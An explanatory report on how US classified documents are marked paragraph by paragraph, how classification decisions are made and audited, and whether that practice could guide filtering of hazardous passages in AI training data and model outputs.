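# Portion marking of classified documents as a precedent for restricting hazardous passages in AI outputs and training data

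## What is portion marking, and how might it apply to an AI model?

Portion marking means labelling each part of a classified document with its own level of secrecy, so that readers can tell which parts need protection and which they may pass on. United States government rules require it. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables, charts and bullets also count. The label is a short symbol in front of the portion: (U) for unclassified, (C) for confidential, (S) for secret or (TS) for top secret. The fictional memo below is marked this way.

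> **SECRET**
>
> Subject: (U) Winter readiness of the Cape Morrow radar station
>
> 1. (U) The station tracks ships and aircraft along the northern coast. It has a staff of 40.
>
> 2. (C) In very cold weather the backup generator fails to start about one time in six.
>
> 3. (S) During a power failure the station cannot detect aircraft flying below 300 metres.
>
> 4. (U) Staff should order winter fuel by October 1 and report late deliveries to the supply office.
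>
> **SECRET**

A reader with no security clearance could receive the subject line and paragraphs 1 and 4, which are enough to know what the station does and when to order the fuel. Unless someone renumbers the paragraphs, the reader would also learn that two are missing. A colleague cleared for Confidential material could read paragraph 2 as well, if the job required it. The overall marking at the top and bottom of the memo is SECRET because it follows the most sensitive portion, which here is one paragraph out of four. If the memo had only this overall marking, a clerk would have to treat the fuel deadline as secret.

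The layout follows the samples in *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. A real memo would also carry a block of text stating who classified it, on what grounds and until when.

### Levels, clearance and need to know

The requirement comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a presidential directive that is still in force; ISOO (2026) set out appeal procedures under it as recently as August. The order defines three levels by the harm that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. That harm is "damage" to the national security for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify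 or describe the damage. Information that is not classified at any of these levels is "Unclassified".

So the level depends more on consequences than on subject. Two sentences about the same radar can have different markings, as they do in the memo. Subject still matters, because officials may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, the vulnerabilities of installations, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

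A marking is of little use unless someone checks who is reading. The Obama administration's order lets a person see classified information only if they meet three conditions. An agency must have found them eligible, which is roughly what people mean by a clearance, and they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need-to-know", which means an official has determined that they require the specific information for a lawful government task. An analyst who has a Top Secret clearance but works on crop forecasts is not entitled to read paragraph 3.

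### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a program that predicts text. It learns from a training corpus, a body of text drawn from sources such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable in future. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's predictions.

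More exactly, training tries to lower a sum with one term for each token:

−log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

Here p is the probability the model gave the actual next token, given the tokens before it. If the model gave the last word of a sentence a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6, and training adjusts the weights more. Because each token has its own term, a developer can in principle drop the terms for one paragraph and keep those for the paragraphs around it.

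A trained model's weights contain no separate record of a given training paragraph for anyone to mark (S), because what the model learned from that paragraph is spread across weights that also hold what it learned from everything else. The model can still sometimes repeat a passage of its training text word for word, but more often it restates the passage or combines it with material from other sources.

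To write an answer, the model predicts in the same way from the user's question. It produces probabilities for the next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. A 500-token answer ordinarily takes 500 rounds. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. This changes what the model tends to write but not the procedure.

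### Hazardous content, and where a marking could go

Government classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. AI developers have a broader concern, because a model can learn dangerous information from a published journal article that no official had the power to classify. From here on, "hazardous content" means text that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as the key technical steps towards a mass-casualty weapon. It usually concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) identifies biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity as domains in which different users warrant different capabilities.

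"Materially" is an important word in that definition because most writing about dangerous subjects helps nobody do harm. Suppose a 40-paragraph review article about a livestock virus has 38 paragraphs that a vet needs, covering symptoms, the history of outbreaks, vaccines and the cost to farmers. The other two describe how to change the virus so that the vaccines stop working, and only those two are hazardous content.

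Portion marking could apply to this article at either of two points. A developer could mark the passages of the training text, then exclude the two hazardous paragraphs from training and keep the other 38. Or the developer could leave the training data unchanged and mark the passages of the model's answers. If a user asks about the virus, a program labels each passage of the reply as the model writes it, and the user receives everything except the passages labelled hazardous. A vetted user, such as a vaccine researcher, might receive those too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for controls at both points, from screening training data to filtering once the model is in use.

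The alternatives are all coarser. Document filtering removes the whole review article from the corpus. Blocking the topic removes every article about the virus, or stops the model from discussing it at all. Blocking the request makes the model refuse the user's whole question, including the part about symptoms. In the government's terms, each treats the overall marking as if it applied to every line.

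*Automated U.S. Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (2017), a study of software that assigns secrecy levels to text, expresses the relation as a formula. If a document D has paragraphs P₁ to Pₙ, and C gives the class of a text, then C(D) = max C(Pᵢ), so the document takes the class of its most sensitive paragraph. The maximum is the same whether one paragraph is secret or all of them are, yet the study also notes that in many sensitive documents only a fraction of the text, "sometimes a tiny fraction", is sensitive. In the virus article, filtering by the maximum removes 38 harmless paragraphs along with the two hazardous ones.

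### What others have proposed

Nobody seems to have proposed portion marking by name for an AI model's answers or its training text. Limited searches of the web, research preprints and the news in early December 2026 found no published plan to do this, though one may exist.

The closest parallel to portion marking is a proposed scheme for grading biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, based on how much a type of data is expected to add to a model's dangerous capabilities. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-4 covers data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than the known natural forms. The scheme looks much like the government's classification levels, since expected harm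 sets the level and most material is unrestricted. However, it applies to types of data, such as genetic sequences or the results of a kind of laboratory test, rather than to paragraphs of prose.

Other methods borrowed from military secrecy apply to whole systems. *enclawed* (2026) describes a gateway for AI assistants built on the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal computer security scheme that prevents users from reading material above their own level or writing it to a lower one. In a March 2026 government notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system that is connected to the internet or otherwise lacks accreditation for such material. The notice does not address marking the passages that AI systems produce.

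More work is under way in the opposite direction, applying AI to classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on an October memorandum ordering a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which are the first decisions that information needs protection. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, reported a similar plan for freedom-of-information requests and said it could lead agencies to withhold more. If these projects work, they will produce software that can label passages, which a developer would need to mark text at the scale of a training corpus.

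### Four tests for the analogy

How useful portion marking is as a precedent depends on whether four features of government documents carry over to AI text, and it is not obvious that any of them does.

Portion marking requires reliable labels. Two competent people, or two runs of a program, should give the same passage the same marking, and the marking should be right. The government's existing manual process often falls short of this standard. According to Lawrence, an Air Force notice about ACME described it as prone to high error rates and frequent over-classification. Software has been able to attempt the task for about a decade. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) describes a system that uses real paragraphs with known labels, sorts similar ones into clusters, and trains a separate classifier for each cluster. But a passage may be hard to judge without its context. *Using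 Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) reports an experiment with 981,083 State Department cables in which the useful clues, besides the text itself, included the sender and recipient, the subject line and the office responsible. A paragraph copied from a web page into a training corpus often has none of that information attached.

The passages also have to be separable, so that removing one withholds its contents. Suppose paragraph 4 of the radar memo had included an instruction to post extra lookouts for low-flying aircraft whenever the power fails. Anyone could then work out what was in paragraph 3 from paragraph 4, and marking paragraph 4 (U) would be a mistake.

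Some evidence suggests that removing hazardous material from training data works. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that performed worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left certain viral data out of training. They also cite a later experiment in which further training on sequences from human-infecting viruses made Evo 2 better at predicting such sequences, so the gap lasts only while the missing data stays out of reach. This is at best indirect evidence about paragraphs of English, because both models learn from biological sequences and the developers left out whole classes of data. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume that data gives a model abilities closely related to the information in that data. They write that their framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from the permitted material, and the same would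 be true of a scheme for marking paragraphs.

When an official summarises a Secret paragraph in a new memo, the official carries the (S) marking over to the summary. This is called derivative classification, and ISOO's booklet illustrates it with arrows from the old memo to the new one. A language model also restates its sources all the time, but its weights keep no markings to carry over. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) deals with a version of this problem inside companies, where staff have access to different files. Under its rule, a model given extra training for a group of users may learn only from documents that every member of the group is allowed to read. This rule is safe, and it does without labels inside the model. For a public chatbot, it would restrict training to material fit for the whole public. A developer who wanted to include anything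 else would have to label the answers afresh as the model wrote them.

Last, portion marking requires someone to check whether a reader is authorized. Paragraph 3 is worth writing down because some people are allowed to read it. Most deployed models have no equivalent check because, as *No More, No Less* (2026) observes, a single access point serves all users and all requests. Vanagas and colleagues point out that a capability withheld from an anonymous user is therefore also withheld from a vetted defender using the same deployment. Developers can avoid this by running separate filters or models for vetted customers, an arrangement known as trusted access.

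Researchers have begun to look for ways to restrict access to knowledge within a single model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single set of published weights with a public configuration and a private one that a secret key unlocks. Vanagas and colleagues built a model of 1.7 billion weights in which an operator can turn down 84 internal components separately for each user, and searched for settings that would suppress hazardous knowledge and leave the rest. The settings looked good on the questions used in the search, but on questions held back for a final check, the suppression fell by half or more, the effect on cybersecurity questions reversed, and the model lost some ordinary college-level science. Even a version that worked perfectly would control access to whole areas of knowledge rather than to individual paragraphs. Having a key or an account setting also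 means only that the operator has admitted the user, whereas in government an official has to decide need to know by judging why this person wants this passage.

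## How does a paragraph get its classification marking?

Each label in the Cape Morrow memo comes from a decision about a fact, often made years before the memo. An official with classification authority decides once that the radar's blind spot is Secret. From then on, anyone who writes a paragraph about the blind spot must put (S) in front of it, and most of those writers have no power to classify anything.

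The Obama administration's order sets the standards for classifying and marking a paragraph, and a binding regulation, part 2001 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, supplies the details. The regulation was published in June 2010 as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), and its current text is online in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations. Of the relevant subparts, eCFR's *Classification* explains how officials decide on classification, and eCFR's *Identification and Markings* explains how writers label the result.

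### The first decision

Suppose an engineer at Cape Morrow finds that the radar misses aircraft below 300 metres whenever the power fails. The engineer cannot classify this finding, but must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Only an "original classification authority" can make that decision. This means the President, the Vice President, an agency head, another official the President has designated, or someone who holds the power by written delegation. The delegation names a person or a position, and the recipient cannot delegate the power further. Agencies must keep delegations to the minimum necessary. Classification authorities must take training every year, part of it on avoiding over-classification, and normally lose their authority if they miss it.

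The official who receives the finding checks that it is eligible. The finding already belongs to the government, so what remains is whether it fits one of the eight categories in section 1.4 of the order:

- (a) military operations, plans and weapons
- (b) information received from other governments or produced jointly with them
- (c) intelligence work, including its sources and methods, and code-making and code-breaking
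- (d) American diplomacy and other activities abroad
- (e) science, technology and economics, where they bear on national security
- (f) federal programs that protect nuclear sites and materials
- (g) the strengths and weak points of installations, systems, plans and the like, again where they bear on national security
- (h) developing, making or using weapons of mass destruction

The blind spot falls under category (g). These categories are broad, and a fact can belong to one without being classifiable. The order forbids officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

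The damage test is harder, because the official must be able to say what harm disclosure would do. The harm is easy to describe for the blind spot, since an attacker who knew about it could wait for a power cut and fly in low. However, the regulation requires the official to write a justification only if somebody later challenges the decision or demands access to the information, so the reasoning behind an (S) may exist for years only in the memory of the person who chose it.

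The level depends on how serious the damage would be. Under the order, if there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must not classify it. If the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

Finally, the official sets an end date. Under the regulation, the official first looks for a date or event less than 10 years away when the information will stop being sensitive. If there isn't one, the official uses 10 years, or a date up to 25 years away if 10 years isn't suitable. An event has to be reasonably definite and foreseeable, such as the arrival of a new generator at Cape Morrow. The identities of confidential human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years.

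### Writing the decision into a guide

The official cannot check every future document that mentions Cape Morrow. Instead, the agency enters the decision in a security classification guide, a list of facts with the treatment each one requires. A guide for the station might include these entries, which are invented:

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The station's mission, location and staff numbers | U | None | Not applicable |
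| How often the backup generator fails | C | 1.4(g) | When a new generator enters service |
| What the radar cannot detect during a power failure | S | 1.4(g) | 10 years after the decision |

A real classification guide must also name the original classification authority, give a contact for questions and show when the agency issued or last reviewed it. The guide needs personal, written approval from an official who is responsible for the program or who runs the agency's whole classification effort. That official must have the authority to classify at the highest level in the guide.

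The regulation requires a guide to state "precisely" which elements need protection. If the second entry read only "electrical power at Cape Morrow", a cautious clerk would mark the winter fuel order Confidential too. Guides may also list unclassified elements "when useful", as in the first row, which gives a writer a clear basis for using (U). Agencies must review their guides at least once every five years to check whether each entry still meets the standard for classification and whether users' recent decisions have matched the guide's intent.

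### Marking the paragraphs

The writer of the memo uses the guide to label one portion at a time. The regulation's list of portions includes graphics, sub-paragraphs and even a signature block if it is classified.

Sub-paragraphs have their own rule. If a paragraph and all its sub-paragraphs are at the same level, one symbol at the start is enough. If the levels differ, the writer must mark every segment, as in this fictional example:

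> 5. (U) The station has two sources of electrical power.
>
>    a. (U) The main supply comes from the town of Morrow.
>
>    b. (C) The backup generator fails to start about one time in six in very cold weather.

Each symbol covers only its own segment, so sub-paragraph b does not make paragraph 5 Confidential. The reason stated in the regulation is to avoid over-classifying any segment. But any segment, however small, can raise the overall marking of the document. If paragraph 5 were a complete memo, it would have CONFIDENTIAL at the top and bottom because of sub-paragraph b.

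The same principle applies to references. The subject line of a classified email gets a label based on its own words, whatever the message contains. A web link gets a label based on its text, even if it leads to a page with a higher classification. A reader can therefore learn from a sentence marked (U) that a secret report exists and where it is, provided those facts are not secret themselves.

The highest portion marking sets the document's overall marking, except that an official can classify a compilation in which every portion is marked (U). The writer can mark each inside page with either the highest level on that page or the level of the whole document.

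When only a small part of a document is classified, the order also requires the writer, "whenever practicable", to avoid mixing levels by moving that part to a classified addendum or preparing a version that can circulate at a lower level. The Cape Morrow memo, for example, could go out as an unclassified notice about fuel with a one-page Secret attachment.

### Reusing the memo

Most people who apply markings are derivative classifiers, who carry over someone else's classification decision. The Obama administration's order defines their work as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" classified information. They don't need classification authority, but they must take training at least every two years and put their name or identifier on the documents they mark.

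The memo from the previous section has (U), (C) and (S) paragraphs, so it is SECRET overall. Suppose an analyst writes in a report on coastal defences: "A pilot who stayed low could pass Cape Morrow unseen while the station was without power." The sentence uses new wording and omits the figure of 300 metres, but it still reveals what the radar cannot detect during a power failure, which the guide protects. The analyst therefore marks the paragraph (S), which makes the whole report SECRET even if its other 50 paragraphs are unclassified. The report's "Derived From" line identifies the memo, its office of origin and its date, and its "Declassify On" line repeats the memo's instruction.

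A clerk then copies paragraph 4, about ordering fuel by October 1, into a notice for the staff room. The notice contains nothing else from the memo, so it is unclassified. The clerk does not need permission from the official who classified the blind spot, and the SECRET marking at the top of the memo does not apply to the notice. If the clerk added the failure rate from paragraph 2, the notice would become CONFIDENTIAL.

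Some cases are less clear. A budget request might read, "The station should have a second generator before winter," which hints at a problem with the first generator without giving a failure rate. President Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) required the writer to determine whether the new information was "in substance the same" as information already classified. The current definition omits the phrase but still requires the writer to judge this. The writer cannot make that judgement by counting shared words, since the analyst's sentence shares few words with paragraph 3 and the clerk's notice copies paragraph 4 exactly.

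When a document draws on several classified sources, the writer lists them all and gives the document the longest classification period among them. One source with a long period can keep the whole document classified after the periods for most of its contents have ended, unless someone goes back to the individual sources.

### Sources without portion markings

If the memo had SECRET at the top and bottom but no symbols in between, each of its five portions, counting the subject line, could be (U), (C) or (S). Of the 243 possible combinations, 211 contain at least one (S), and all of those would produce the same overall marking. The analyst and the clerk couldn't tell from the memo which combination was right. They could mark everything they took from it SECRET, which would classify the fuel deadline, or they could guess, which might release the blind spot.

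For this reason, a document without portion markings under an approved waiver must carry a warning not to use it as a source for derivative classification. A writer who needs the information has to consult the guide or find a marked source. If markings are missing through carelessness, the information is still classified, and the order requires anyone who wants to reuse it to ask an appropriate authority for the missing markings.

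The rules make waivers hard to get. An agency head or a senior official must apply to the director of ISOO for a waiver covering a specific category of information, explain why other factors outweigh the benefits of portion marking, and show that the waiver will not obstruct information sharing. Administrative burden alone "will ordinarily not be viewed as sufficient". Intelligence agencies should also attach a statement of support from the Director of National Intelligence, and parts of the Defense Department should attach one from the Secretary of Defense. Every waiver has an expiry date, and the ISOO director must revoke it upon finding abuse. Even with a waiver, the agency must normally add portion markings before it sends a document outside the organisation that produced it.

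A draft, or working paper, needs only a date and the highest classification level of anything in it. The rules for finished documents apply once its author sends it outside the office, files it permanently or keeps it for more than 180 days.

### Answers that a database assembles on request

Software assembles the result of a database query when a user asks for it, so there is no writer who finishes the document and then labels it, as everything above assumes. The classification level may also change from one request to the next. The regulation calls such a result a dynamic document and has a separate rule for it.

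Suppose a database holds 10,000 maintenance records from radar stations, 12 of them Secret and the rest unclassified. A user asks for October's fuel deliveries and gets 40 records, all unclassified. If the system can work out the actual markings, it must apply and display them. The simplest way would be to store a label with each record and show the highest label among the 40, here "Unclassified".

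If a database has no mechanism for marking each result by its own content, it marks every result at the highest level of information it holds. The system therefore marks the fuel deliveries SECRET because of 12 records that the user never saw. It must also warn on every page that the content may include elements that are unclassified or at a lower level than the one displayed, and that nobody may use the content as a source for derivative classification.

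The regulation treats this safe default as a stopgap. It encourages users to ask about individual elements "to avoid unnecessary classification" and obstacles to sharing, and requires agencies to provide guides and contacts who can answer. A user who builds a report from the results must mark each portion properly, and should contact the agency that owns the database if in doubt. Chat rooms on classified systems work similarly. The room displays the highest level it permits, and users may not treat a message as a source unless it has its own full set of markings.

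This marking rule comes closest to an AI developer's situation, because a model's answer is also a document that did not exist until somebody asked for it, although the regulation does not govern public chatbots. The database still has its 10,000 separate records, each of which can hold a label. A model has only weights, so a developer cannot find the level of an answer by looking up the levels of the passages behind it. Without another mechanism, the government's default would give every answer the level of the most hazardous passage in the training corpus. An answer about baking bread would get the same marking as one about nerve agents, and a company that had trained on even one restricted passage could release nothing to the public.

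To avoid this, a developer would have to build the mechanism, a program that reads each finished passage and judges it on its own contents. The scheme would then be only as good as that program. The ban on reuse would matter too, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. Under the government's rule, they could not add unlabelled output to a new corpus as though someone had marked it (U).

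### How the requirement became mandatory

The government's requirement was much weaker half a century ago. In March 1972, President Nixon told departments in *Executive Order 11652* to show, "to the extent practicable", which portions of a document were classified, to make excerpting easier. In May, the National Security Council (1972) issued a directive that writers "should" mark each section, part or paragraph where practicable, but only when a document mixed classification levels or contained unclassified material.

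This probably changed little at the CIA. The agency's *Classification Management* (1976) includes a memo from a staff member who had been asked how to improve classification. The writer brought up paragraph marking as an idea "which I hesitate to mention", thinking it might make authors take time to consider their choices but expecting people who wanted to thwart the system to do so anyway. The writer also reported that many colleagues had never heard of the 1972 order or had forgotten it.

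President Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) removed the escape clause. It said each classified document "shall" indicate clearly which portions were classified and at what level. Only the director of the new Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) could grant waivers, for good cause and for specified classes of documents or information. Every later order has kept the word "shall", but presidents have disagreed about who may grant exceptions. Reagan's order let agency heads waive the requirement for their own agencies, as long as they notified ISOO. President Clinton's *Classified National Security Information* (1995), which replaced it, returned the power to ISOO's director and required the director to revoke a waiver on finding that it had been abused. It also had writers mark the portions that were exempt from the usual 10-year limit on secrecy. President George W. Bush's amended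 version, *Executive Order 12958* (2003), dropped that extra label and made the originating agency responsible for the markings. The 2009 order allows only "temporary" waivers.

Presidents have reversed the rule for doubtful cases more than once. Carter told officials to choose the less restrictive level, or not to classify. Reagan required officials in reasonable doubt to protect the information as classified, and at the higher of the possible levels, until an authority made a decision, which was due within 30 days. Clinton again told officials not to classify when there was significant doubt. Bush's order left that instruction out, and Obama's restored it. A company that labels hazardous passages also has to choose a default for doubtful cases, and U.S. presidents have not agreed on one.

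The current regulation keeps some of the flexibility of 1972 for electronic material. It requires markings on such material, including portion markings, "to the extent that such marking is practical".

### Nuclear weapons information

Restricted Data is largely outside the portion-marking requirement. This is the legal term for information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act controls it, separately from the executive order.

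Writers must mark the subject or title of a document that contains Restricted Data. Marking other portions is "permitted, but not required" in the 2019 text of the Energy Department's rule, which LegalFix's *Section 1045.140* reproduces, and each agency sets its own policy. An agency that marks portions must show both the level and the category, for example with "SRD" for Secret Restricted Data. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, in the July 2026 text on the eCFR, also exempts documents containing Restricted Data from paragraph marking. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) notes changes within the previous two weeks, so the 2019 wording of the Energy Department's rule may be out of date.

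eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires derivative decisions about Restricted Data to rest on a guide, a classification bulletin or a portion-marked source. A report without portion markings is none of these, so a specially trained classifier has to go back to the guidance for each fact that someone wants to reuse. The regulations also discourage agencies from mixing Restricted Data with ordinary classified information. If an agency mixes them without marking the portions, the document cannot be used as a source at all.

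Where the Energy Department does use portion marking, it defines a portion more finely than ISOO does, as any section that a person can reasonably separate, including a sentence or a phrase. The department also presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until its director of classification rules on it, whereas officials following the executive order must leave doubtful information unclassified.

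This weakens the precedent somewhat. Weapon design is the classified subject closest to what AI developers mean by hazardous content, and for it the government relies mainly on detailed guides and people trained to classify documents. Paragraph labels are optional.

### Requests from the public

People outside the government can request the Cape Morrow memo under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act requires an agency to release any "reasonably segregable" portion of a record after deleting the parts exempt from disclosure, so the agency cannot withhold the whole memo just because it is marked SECRET at the top. It would probably have to release the subject line and paragraphs 1 and 4. Carter's order also used the phrase "reasonably segregable" for requests to declassify documents. "Reasonably" leaves some room for judgement, since an agency need not release a page on which only a few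 disconnected words would remain.

A reviewer starts from the portion markings but is not bound by them. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the Act's exemption for national security secrets covers only records that "are in fact properly classified" under an executive order. If the official who marked paragraph 3 had no authority to classify it, or if disclosure could no longer do any damage, the (S) would not justify withholding the paragraph under that exemption. Paragraph 2 might have become releasable on the day the new generator entered service, even though every copy in the files was still marked (C).

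A (U) marking also doesn't guarantee release. An unclassified paragraph might contain an employee's medical details, which the Act protects for privacy reasons. An agency can also classify previously undisclosed information after someone requests it, if the information meets the usual standards. The agency head, the deputy or the senior official responsible for classification must take part in the decision or direct it, document by document.

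## Has paragraph marking kept over-classification down?

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of paragraph marking on its own, so the evidence is indirect. Auditors have read thousands of classified documents since the early 1990s and found wrong or missing markings in a large share of them, often more than half. They have found over-classification less often, with rates ranging from zero to about a quarter of the documents in a sample. The closest thing to a test is the State Department, where staff hardly ever marked paragraphs around 1990. Its experience suggests that documents without portion markings do spread unnecessary secrecy, but it can't show how much secrecy the markings prevent elsewhere.

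### Marking errors and over-classification

Suppose the writer of the Cape Morrow memo puts (S) in front of the paragraph about the radar's blind spot but doesn't name the source of the classification. This is a marking error. The paragraph is still rightly Secret, but a later reader will struggle to check where the decision came from. Now suppose another writer fills in every line correctly but puts (S) in front of the paragraph about the fuel deadline, which contains nothing that could damage national security. This is over-classification, and an auditor who checked only the layout would miss it.

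A missing portion marking is a marking error too, but it can cause over-classification when somebody reuses the document.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that over-classification interfered with information sharing, and in 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act. The Act required inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, to review their agencies' classification practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, summarised the results from 13 agencies. Neither the 2009 executive order nor its regulation defines over-classification, so CIGIE used a working definition from ISOO, which covers information that should not be classified at all and information classified at too high a level.

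Most of the inspectors concentrated on procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* faults the Defense Department's inspector general for studying how officials classify information and neglecting what they classify and why. Steven Aftergood, who directed the federation's project on government secrecy, criticised the Justice Department's audit on similar grounds. He told Courthouse News that the root of the problem was "mistakes in judgment about what to classify".

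The criticism is fair, but the work Aftergood wanted is hard. An auditor can compare a document's layout with a checklist, but to decide whether a paragraph deserves secrecy, the auditor has to understand its subject and predict the harm from releasing it. According to CIGIE, the inspector general at the Environmental Protection Agency thought parts of a scientific report were over-classified, but was satisfied after the agency's security office explained what threat their release would pose.

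### What the audits found

The earliest review in the table below is *Classified Information* (1993) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Its auditors read 225 recent documents from two State Department bureaus and 120 from the Pentagon's policy office, and asked the writers why they had classified them. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) covers documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. The Defense inspector general and the Justice inspector general (DOJ OIG) published their first reviews under the Act in 2013. CIA's *Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2015) reports findings by the agency's own classification specialists, and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers on-site inspections of five agencies.

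| Review | Documents | Marking errors | Over-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1993 | 345 | In 22%, not counting missing portion markings at State | Clear in 4%, suspected in another 12.5% |
| GAO, 2006 | 111 | In 84% | Suspected in 26% |
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | 220 | Discrepancies of some kind in 70% | About 10% over-classified or otherwise misclassified |
| DOJ OIG, 2013 | 141 | 357 errors in total | In several documents |
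| CIA, 2015 | 2,614 | 85% lacked some or all portion markings | About 5% |
| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | 161 | Errors or discrepancies in 34% | No separate figure |

These figures don't form a trend, because the reviewers looked at different offices and counted different things. GAO did not draw a random sample in 2006 because nobody knew how many classified documents the Pentagon held, and it warned that its results could not be generalized to the whole department.

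The offices responsible confirmed only some of the over-classification GAO suspected. In 2006 GAO questioned the classification of 29 documents, and the offices replied about 17 of them. In 13 of the 17, GAO had doubted whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed protection. The offices agreed that the information was unclassified in five cases and that it should drop from Secret to Confidential in a sixth. GAO also found ten cases of a document seeming to treat similar information differently. An auditor can spot such inconsistency only when the writer has labelled the parts separately.

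At the Justice Department, the 357 errors mostly concerned who had classified a document, what source it came from and when it should be declassified. DOJ OIG found no sign of widespread misclassification, although it considered the department susceptible to it. Two of the mistakes it found show how over-classification happens. Courthouse News reported that one official had classified the names of public laws, arguing that they could reveal the nature of a secret program. An FBI official said another wrong marking was a practice from a previous job at a different intelligence agency.

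A high rate of marking errors is weak evidence of over-classification. In 2013 the inspector general of the U.S. Agency for International Development examined 21 documents and found that none was over-classified but only five were marked correctly. HHS OIG's *Originally and Derivatively Classified Documents Met Most Federal Requirements* reports that 36 of 43 health department documents met every requirement and that the other seven failed only because portion markings were missing.

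The clearest sign of progress in CIGIE's summary, a drop in the number of inspectors general who found over-classification, is no evidence that the problem shrank. Five of the 13 found it in 2013 and three in 2016, but the number who did not address the question rose from six to nine. Among those who did address it, five of seven found over-classification in 2013 and three of four in 2016.

The share of Defense Department documents with marking errors fell slightly, from 70% in 2013 to 63% in 2016. Every Defense email in the first review had an error, compared with 85% in the second. At the Department of Homeland Security, reviewers counted 59 errors in 372 documents and later 48 in 269, a small increase per document. ISOO's 34% for fiscal 2024 is lower than most earlier figures, but four of the five agencies it inspected mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and its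 inspectors had trouble finding documents to review. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" without listing them.

ISOO also examined nine classification guides in fiscal 2024, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found a deficiency in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each element of information. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. At another agency that ISOO inspected, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees interviewed knew it existed.

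This matters more for portion marking than a missing signature does. If the Cape Morrow guide had no level for the generator's failure rate, one careful writer could mark a paragraph (U) and another could mark the same paragraph (C), and an auditor would have no basis for choosing between them. The Defense Department's inspector general surveyed 129 derivative classifiers in 2013, and 60% said they had seen similar information marked at different levels in different documents.

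### What happens when writers leave paragraphs unmarked

From 1982, the State Department had a waiver that let its staff classify a whole document without marking the paragraphs. The waiver was for documents that were unlikely to leave the department or to be used as a source for other documents. GAO found that staff used it for almost everything. Of the 225 State documents in GAO's review, only 13 had portion markings.

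ISOO had seen the same habit in a review it reported in 1990. Only 5.4% of the classified State Department documents had proper portion markings or were too short to need any. Another 29.1% lacked them, and 65.5% had a note that the entire text was classified. More than a third of the documents with this note contained portions that did not appear to meet the standard for classification. State officials had therefore apparently over-classified at least part of more than a fifth of all the documents, and readers could not tell from the note which part.

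GAO's figures also allow a crude comparison, which GAO did not make. At State, where staff rarely marked paragraphs, the auditors found clear or suspected over-classification in 46 of 225 documents, or 20%. At the Pentagon's policy office, where only 19 of 120 documents lacked portion markings, they found it in 12 of the 120, or 10%. We would expect such a difference if marking paragraphs made writers more careful. But the two offices dealt with different subjects, and training at State was poor. Of 84 State employees GAO questioned about their documents, 41 did not know or recognise any of the criteria for classification.

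The effects probably spread beyond the State Department. ISOO officials told GAO that other writers perpetuated unnecessary classification when they used unmarked State documents as sources. GAO recommended requiring agencies to get ISOO's approval for waivers, and President Clinton's 1995 order did so. The State Department also changed its manual to allow no exemptions from portion marking.

The CIA's figures, however, suggest that a well-trained staff can classify sensibly without labelling every paragraph. In its 2015 review, 2,227 of 2,614 documents lacked some or all of their portion markings, yet only about 5% of the documents were over-classified. The agency told ISOO that its writers tended to choose the right level for the right reasons.

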